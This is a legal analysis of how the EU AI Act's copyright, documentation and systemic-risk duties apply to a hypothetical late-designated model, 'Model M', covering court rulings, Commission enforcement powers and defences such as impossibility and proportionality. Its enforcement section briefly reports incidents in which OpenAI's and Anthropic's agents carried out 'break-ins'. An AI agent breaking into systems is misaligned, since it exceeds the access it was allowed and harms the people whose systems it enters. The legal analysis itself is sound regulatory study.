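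The Code's commitment on rights reservations covers only crawlers that the provider runs or has others run on its behalf. A provider that downloaded a ready-made dataset can fully meet this commitment and still have trained on works whose owners had objected. Copyright law still applies to that dataset, and following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

xAI has not accepted these measures. The European Commission lists the company as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter, so xAI must show by other means that it complies with the copyright and transparency duties.

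### When legacy models need no retraining

Paragraph 111 of the Guidelines frees the providers of legacy models from having to retrain a model or make it unlearn something. The European Commission grants this allowance in any of three situations:

- It is not possible to retrain or unlearn "for actions performed in the past".
- Some of the information about the training data is not available.
- Retrieving that information would place a disproportionate burden on the provider.

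To remove a work completely, the provider would have to find every copy in the data, including long quotations on other websites, and retrain the model without them. For Model M, the computing alone would cost about $9 million. Unlearning is far cheaper, but it mostly hides what a model has learned rather than removing it. The provider would also still need the text of the work and a way to check that the model can no longer produce it.

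The wording about past actions is hard to apply. If "not possible" means physically impossible, the allowance would almost never apply on this ground, because a provider can nearly always retrain a model if it is willing to pay. The Commission may instead mean that a provider can't undo a copy it has already made, but that reading would excuse every legacy provider and make the other two grounds unnecessary.

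The other two grounds both concern information, and the burden that counts is the cost of retrieving it, not the cost of retraining. Suppose two companies' crawlers ignored the same newspaper's rights reservation in 2024. The company that deleted its logs can rely on the missing information, while the one that kept complete records knows which articles it copied and so has to argue that repair is impossible. The company with better records therefore has the weaker excuse, which can hardly be what the Commission wanted.

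A provider that relies on the allowance must clearly disclose and justify each instance in both its copyright policy and its public training summary. If it no longer knows which works it copied, it could write that its crawler did not check robots.txt before a certain date and that the logs no longer exist. Rightsholders will probably find this in the training summary, because the Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it.

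Paragraph 111 also implies that a legacy provider in none of the three situations might have to retrain or unlearn. Article 53(1)(c) mentions neither. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding and can't create such a requirement, and the Commission doesn't explain where else it would come from.

### Models released after 2 August 2025

The allowance does not cover Model M, and the Commission does not address retraining or unlearning for models released after 2 August 2025. A model released on 3 August 2025 therefore lacks the allowance, even if a model trained on the same data and released two days earlier has it.

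A rightsholder could infer that providers of later models must retrain or unlearn, because the Commission excused only providers of older ones. The directive gives this reading some support, since member states had to write the reservation into national law by June 2021 and the rule was therefore not new to anyone training a model in 2025.

The Act requires a "policy", and under Recital 108 the AI Office should check that a provider has one without assessing the training data work by work. It would be odd if the Office could order a provider to remove a particular novel without examining whether it had been copied unlawfully. Article 53(1)(c) alone therefore probably doesn't oblige Model M's provider to retrain. The Office could still treat thousands of ignored rights reservations as evidence that the provider had no working policy when it released the model. The provider also has to describe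 in its training summary how it respected those reservations.

None of this protects the provider from a lawsuit. The Guidelines concern only the AI Act, and a court that finds an infringement can apply the remedies of copyright law.

### Does a trained model contain the works?

In a lawsuit, much may depend on whether the trained model itself counts as a copy of the works it was trained on. If it does, the provider copies those works again whenever it loads the weights onto another server, and a rightsholder could try to stop the provider from using the model. Otherwise, the claim about training is limited to the copies the provider made while collecting and processing the data.

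In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on 11 November 2025 in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the case concerned lyrics by nine German authors and that the court found OpenAI's models had used them unlawfully. The court accepted that the exception for text and data mining can cover creating training datasets. But it held that a model infringes the right of reproduction if someone can reconstruct the lyrics from its parameters, so the model may itself be a copy.

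*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, objects that this reasoning stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and treats statistical patterns as fixed copies. The ruling also has limited reach. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so models are unusually likely to memorise them, and Model M's weights can't hold most of its training text word for word. Still, the reasoning is a problem for providers because a model can memorise a work whose owner never made a reservation, so a company that obeyed every robots.txt file could lose a similar case.

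A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the weights do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, but later allowed Getty to appeal that point.

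Both judgments come from courts of first instance, and the London one applies British law, so neither settles the question for the EU. They also conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court dealt with texts that the models could repeat, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the model held no copies.

A test that fits both outcomes comes from the United States. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work from it. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, though the article says he had no clients as of July 2026.)

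Such a test would help late providers if European courts adopted it. Unlearning that makes a novel hard to extract might end the claim that the model is a copy, even if some trace of the novel remains in the weights. Unlearning would be less reliable for published weights, because anyone can retrain them.

The EU Court of Justice could answer the question for the whole Union, but it may not do so in its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. According to Hengeler Mueller, which represents Google, the Court's Grand Chamber held a hearing on 10 March 2026. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, has urged the Court to be cautious, partly because the facts in the referral are unclear.

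Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training, since there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also reasons that the press publishers' right covers "online use" of articles, and training isn't such a use. For completeness, he adds that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training on protected works. Companies must still respect reservations and may not take works from obviously illegal sources.

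*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also discusses the trained model itself and whether EU copyright can apply to training outside the EU. But Szpunar cautions that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but have set no date for the judgment. If they follow his advice on the training questions, the status of trained models will remain unresolved, much as predicted in Verfassungsblog (2025).

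### Is the allowance fair to rightsholders?

The public arguments mostly concern training in general, but they also apply to paragraph 111. In Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Like Company argues that training systematically reproduced its articles, and that the exception doesn't apply because the use caused economic harm and was not scientific research. The publisher adds that the chatbot's answers replace visits to its website. A rightsholder who thinks this way will see little value in a disclosure, because the provider admits that it ignored the reservation but keeps selling the model.

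Rightsholders can also point to the Code, whose recitals describe copyright as preventive and based on prior consent. An owner who reserved their rights before the crawl did everything the law requires. That reservation protects them less if the provider can explain itself two years later and keep the benefit of training on the work.

Providers can reply that removal is out of proportion to the harm. If the newspaper's website had 200,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, it supplied about 0.001% of Model M's training text, so retraining for each justified complaint would be absurd. They can also cite Szpunar's view that most training is lawful, which leaves in dispute only works whose rightsholders have reserved their rights and works from unlawful sources. And rightsholders can still sue, because the allowance doesn't affect their claims under copyright law.

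Legal scholars disagree about the underlying question. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve acts of reproduction. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), which Google funded, is more favourable to providers.

The cost argument is convincing for retraining but much less so for cheaper remedies. A provider that knows which websites it should have skipped can block their text in the model's answers, delete its stored copies and offer to pay the copyright owners. The allowance requires none of this. A licence agreed in 2027 could also settle an owner's claims over past use, even though the provider can't undo the crawl.

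### The grade for Model M

If Model M's crawler respected every reservation but the provider failed to write down its policy, the provider can now describe what it did and adopt the remaining measures. Article 53(1)(c) is then *met in full*, though the written policy is late. If the crawler ignored reservations, the duty is *met in part*, and the requirement to honour those reservations is *no longer met*. A provider that can't tell whether its crawler respected reservations should assume the lower grade, unless it still has the crawler's code and can check whether the program read robots.txt.

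## What follows in law when a duty can no longer be met?

If Model M's crawler ignored rights reservations in 2025, or its engineers kept no notes on the training run, the provider can't fix that in 2027. The Act has no general rule for this situation. The outcome depends on what the Commission demands and on how far EU law excuses a company that can't comply.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose AI models, test their models, request measures and impose fines.

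Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for any other information it needs, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of these powers. A provider that never kept a record can truthfully answer only that the record doesn't exist, which may reveal a breach. If the provider instead reconstructed the record in 2027 and presented it as a note from 2025, that would be misleading, and the Commission can fine a company for that separately.

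**Evaluations (Article 92).** The Commission may test a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. A provider with poor records is therefore more likely to have its model tested. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It allows the Commission to request the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did.

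Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider make changes or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, €15 million is the higher amount, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to supply information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* contains only one maximum for all infringements.

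A fine also requires that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice interpreted the same requirement in data protection law and held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it knew. Model M's provider could hardly have known in March 2026 that Article 55 would apply to it, but it could not make that argument about anything it neglects after 15 January 2027.

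Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on supplying the model, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must identify a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and make a prima facie finding of an infringement. This power appears in the implementing regulation but not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101, so a provider could argue that the Commission exceeded its task of settling the procedural details.

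### Article 93 does not name Article 55

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the general power to request "appropriate measures to comply" covers only "the obligations set out in Articles 53 and 54". Article 54 is about authorised representatives. The four systemic-risk duties are in Article 55, so this wording leaves them out. Christoph and the Future of Life Institute both describe the power more broadly, as if it covered a provider's obligations in general.

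The Commission can still request mitigation measures, but only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The table shows the difference this condition makes for some problems Model M might have.

| Problem | Duty | What the Commission can do short of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| No list of crawled websites | Article 53(1)(d) | Request appropriate measures, such as an approximate list |
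| Poor testing | Article 55(1)(a) | Test the model itself |
| Dangerous knowledge of biology | Article 55(1)(b) | Request mitigation if its evaluation raises a serious concern |
| An unreported incident | Article 55(1)(c) | Request information about the incident |
| Badly protected weights | Article 55(1)(d) | Request mitigation if its evaluation raises a serious concern |

In any of these cases, the Commission can request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model if that is "necessary and appropriate". It can also fine the provider for breaching Article 55, because Article 101 covers all "relevant provisions" of the Act. Somewhat oddly, the Commission can ask directly for a missing copyright policy, but for a missing risk assessment it has to choose between a dialogue, its own evaluation, a fine and a restriction on sales.

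The Commission might try to close the gap with two arguments, but neither is convincing. First, Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, and Article 93 names Article 53 as a whole, so the Commission could present a request to comply with Article 55 as a request to cooperate. That reading would make Article 93's list of articles pointless. Second, the Commission could cite a recital, reproduced by Springlex, under which compliance "should be enforceable, inter alia, through requests to take appropriate measures". But a recital can't extend a power to make requests that providers can be fined for ignoring. EU lawmakers also left Article 93's list unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

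The gap mostly helps a late provider. The Commission can't use the general power to make Model M's provider filter its pre-training data retroactively. It can demand that the provider reduce a risk, which later safeguards may achieve. But if the Commission has no mild remedy, it may impose a severe one sooner, so the provider has good reason to offer commitments early.

### Impossibility

EU courts rarely accept impossibility as a defence. In *Valsabbia* (1980), steelmakers challenged fines for selling reinforcing bars below a compulsory minimum price, arguing that the economic crisis had left them no choice. The Court of Justice rejected their challenge, holding that an outside cause excuses a company only if it makes compliance objectively impossible and leaves no alternative to breaking the rule.

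The Court was more lenient in an earlier case about export licences, *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970). It accepted that a trader could be excused if unusual circumstances outside its control had consequences that, despite taking all due care, it could have avoided only at excessive sacrifice. But the farm-trade rules in that case provided for such an excuse, and the AI Act doesn't.

The provider of the *open* Model M has the best claim. It deleted its notes while it was exempt from technical documentation, and nobody can now recover the engineers' reasons. The designation is the outside cause. The Commission could reply that the exemption always had a limit and that a company at 63% of the compute threshold should have seen the risk of designation. That standard of care seems harsh, because it would require companies to obey rules that don't apply to them.

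The provider of the closed Model M is worse off if it deleted the web addresses needed for the training summary. It already had to provide the summary at release, so its own decision to delete them, rather than the designation, made the duty impossible to meet.

A provider that should have notified can't use this defence for the steps it skipped. The company in the earlier example crossed the compute threshold in October 2025 and then had at least three months to test its model before release. Nothing outside the company prevented it from testing, so its own failure to test is the only reason that testing before release is now impossible.

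### Proportionality

Proportionality limits what the Commission may do about a breach, but doesn't excuse the breach. In *Fedesa* (1990), companies challenged an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. The Court asked whether the ban was suitable and necessary, whether a less onerous measure was available, and whether the burden was out of proportion to the aim. It upheld the ban and accepted that an important aim can justify substantial losses for some traders.

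This argument works well for Model M's provider against a demand that has little to do with present risk. Withdrawing the model because nobody recorded why training stopped at 15 trillion tokens would protect hardly anyone. Requiring the provider to explain the gap and keep better records for its next model would be less onerous and about as useful. The argument is much weaker if testers find that the model helps people make biological weapons and the filters don't prevent it, because withdrawal may then be the least onerous measure that works.

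The company that failed to notify can also invoke proportionality, but it has less to gain. In setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. This company kept the AI Office from supervising its model for more than a year. It also spent less than competitors that did the work on time, and a fine that let it keep that saving would do little to deter other companies.

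### Retroactive penalties

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The Court of Justice applied the same principle in *Kirk* (1984), before the Charter existed. The United Kingdom had prosecuted a Danish captain for fishing in its coastal waters in early January 1983, just after the EU rules that allowed it to exclude him had expired. The EU adopted new rules later that month and backdated them to 1 January, but the Court held that the backdating could not justify punishing him.

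The Commission can't fine Model M's provider for releasing the model in March 2026 without a risk assessment, but it can require one in January 2027, even though training has finished. New rules normally apply at once to the future effects of situations that began before them, and a model still on the market continues to have effects. In *Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), for example, the Court applied a new rule on equal treatment to the contract of a Polish language assistant at a German university, although the contract was signed before the rule took effect.

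For the company that should have notified, the duties aren't retroactive because they already applied in October 2025. Whether it can be fined for the whole period is less clear, because Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026. The company can argue that the Commission may penalise only the 166 days from then until its designation on 15 January 2027, and not the ten months before. The Commission could answer that the Act, including the level of the fines, had been public since July 2024. It would still be safer for the Commission to base the fine on the later period, which is long enough to justify a substantial one.

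The company can't count on the case expiring soon either. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, but if the conduct continues, the five years start only when the conduct ends. A request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. On a strict reading, a provider that can never complete its documentation would remain in breach for as long as it sells the model, so the period would not start until it stopped selling. It would be fairer to start the period when the documentation became impossible to complete, but the regulation doesn't provide for that.

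### Legitimate expectations

A company can sometimes hold the authorities to what they led it to expect. The Court's usual test, repeated in *Kahla Thüringen Porzellan* (2010), requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. Silence from the AI Office is not such an assurance, and the 10^25 threshold is not one either, because the Act expressly allows the Commission to designate models below it.

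One useful assurance for Model M's provider is the Guidelines' rule that its duties start only when the Commission informs it of the designation. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will set fines, it limits its own discretion and may not depart from those rules without good reason. By analogy, the Commission could hardly fine the provider for the months before 15 January on the ground that Model M had belonged in the category all along.

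*Mulder* (1988) offers some help to the provider of the open version. Mulder, a Dutch farmer, had accepted an EU payment to stop producing milk for several years. When he wanted to start again, he got no production quota, because the EU had based quotas on a year in which he produced nothing. The Court held that the EU could not put him at a disadvantage precisely because he had taken part in its scheme. The open provider similarly lacks records because it used an exemption that the EU had offered. But nobody encouraged the provider to delete its notes, whereas the EU paid Mulder to stop producing milk.

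The company that failed to notify has nothing comparable. Even a letter from the AI Office confirming that its model was below the threshold would help the company little if it had left out part of the computation.

### Does a provider that can't comply have to withdraw the model?

The Commission can answer all these defences by arguing that compliance is never truly impossible. No company has to sell an AI model in the EU, and one that can't meet the conditions for doing so can stop.

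A state-aid case, *Commission v Belgium* (1986), supports requiring a provider to switch off a model when it can no longer meet a duty. Belgium had failed to recover illegal aid from a maker of ceramic sanitary ware and pleaded that the company didn't have the money. The Court replied that the aim was to abolish the aid, which Belgium could achieve by having the company wound up. If a state may have to liquidate a company to comply with EU law, switching off one product seems a modest requirement.

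The comparison works only where withdrawal achieves the purpose of the duty. Winding up the Belgian company would have ended its unfair advantage. Withdrawing Model M would end the risk from a biological capability that the provider can't control, at least while only the provider holds the weights. But withdrawal wouldn't give rightsholders the missing list of websites. It would also do little about published weights, because the provider can't recall the copies. A demand to recall those copies is one of the few cases in which the strict *Valsabbia* test would clearly excuse a provider.

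Nothing in the Act suggests that late designation should amount to a ban on any model with incomplete records, as it would if every duty that can't be met led to withdrawal. The Act lets the Commission designate models already on the market and treats withdrawal as a measure to use where "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawal therefore makes sense when the missing step leaves a serious risk that nothing else can reduce, but it is hard to justify for gaps that matter only to the historical record.

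### How EU law treats older medical devices

The EU faced a similar problem when its 2017 Medical Devices Regulation replaced the rules under which existing products had been designed. Article 120, as amended in 2023, lets manufacturers keep selling many devices certified under the old directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, provided they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. But the new rules on monitoring devices in use and reporting serious incidents have applied to these products since May 2021. The maker of a pacemaker that still has its old certificate must therefore report a failure under the new rules.

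If the same division were applied to Article 55, Model M's provider would immediately have to report incidents, secure the weights, test the model and add safeguards. Anything that depended on the training run would wait for the next model. This is close to what the provider can do, so it is a sensible guide for the AI Office in deciding what to ask for first.

The comparison with medical devices is less useful as a legal argument. Lawmakers wrote that division into the medical rule, and Article 55 has no equivalent. An older pacemaker had also gone through an independent check under the old law, while nobody outside the company may ever have assessed Model M for systemic risks. The medical rule also only postpones the design requirements. Once the transition ends, a manufacturer without a new certificate has to stop selling new units, so the comparison supports giving a provider more time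 but not excusing it permanently.

### How the AI Act treats older high-risk systems

The AI Act has its own rule for older products in Article 111(2), but it covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system released before the high-risk rules apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the current text of *Article 111*, the cut-off moves with the start date of those rules. An ordinary hiring tool would have to comply from the start only if it were released on or after 2 December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

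A provider could cite this as evidence that lawmakers don't expect companies to redesign finished products, and argue that if an old hiring tool can stay as it is, Model M should be able to as well.

The text suggests the opposite, since the next paragraph, on older general-purpose models, has no such exemption. Besides, most high-risk requirements concern product design, including data and provisions for human oversight, whereas most of Article 55 concerns what a company does while the model is in use.

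A rule based on design changes would also work badly for late designation, because a model can qualify for designation without any change to its weights. Under a rule like Article 111(2), its provider could avoid the duties indefinitely by leaving the model unchanged.

### Enforcement up to early December 2026

No published decision has yet tested these arguments. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine, a formal proceeding or a designation under this part of the Act. The main procedural measure is the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August.

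The AI Office began with information requests. The first, of 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information" and included the extra Article 55 questions for systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found them less simple than the title suggests. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

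On 11 September, in response to a question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its October requests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. Such a case would also matter to late providers, because nobody can now carry out the assessment that was due before a July break-in.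 The Commission would have to decide how much to punish the past failure and how much to require for the future.

The AI Office has limited capacity. Shortly before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can get some outside help, since it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on these models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A former engineer could use the whistleblower channel to report that Model M's provider deleted its records only after the Commission's letter arrived.

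The European Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. The Commission will therefore probably start with dialogue if a late provider discloses its gaps in January and proposes dates for the remaining work. The provider should still put its explanations in writing, because the Commission can later fine it for what it failed to do and must take any binding commitments into account when setting the amount.
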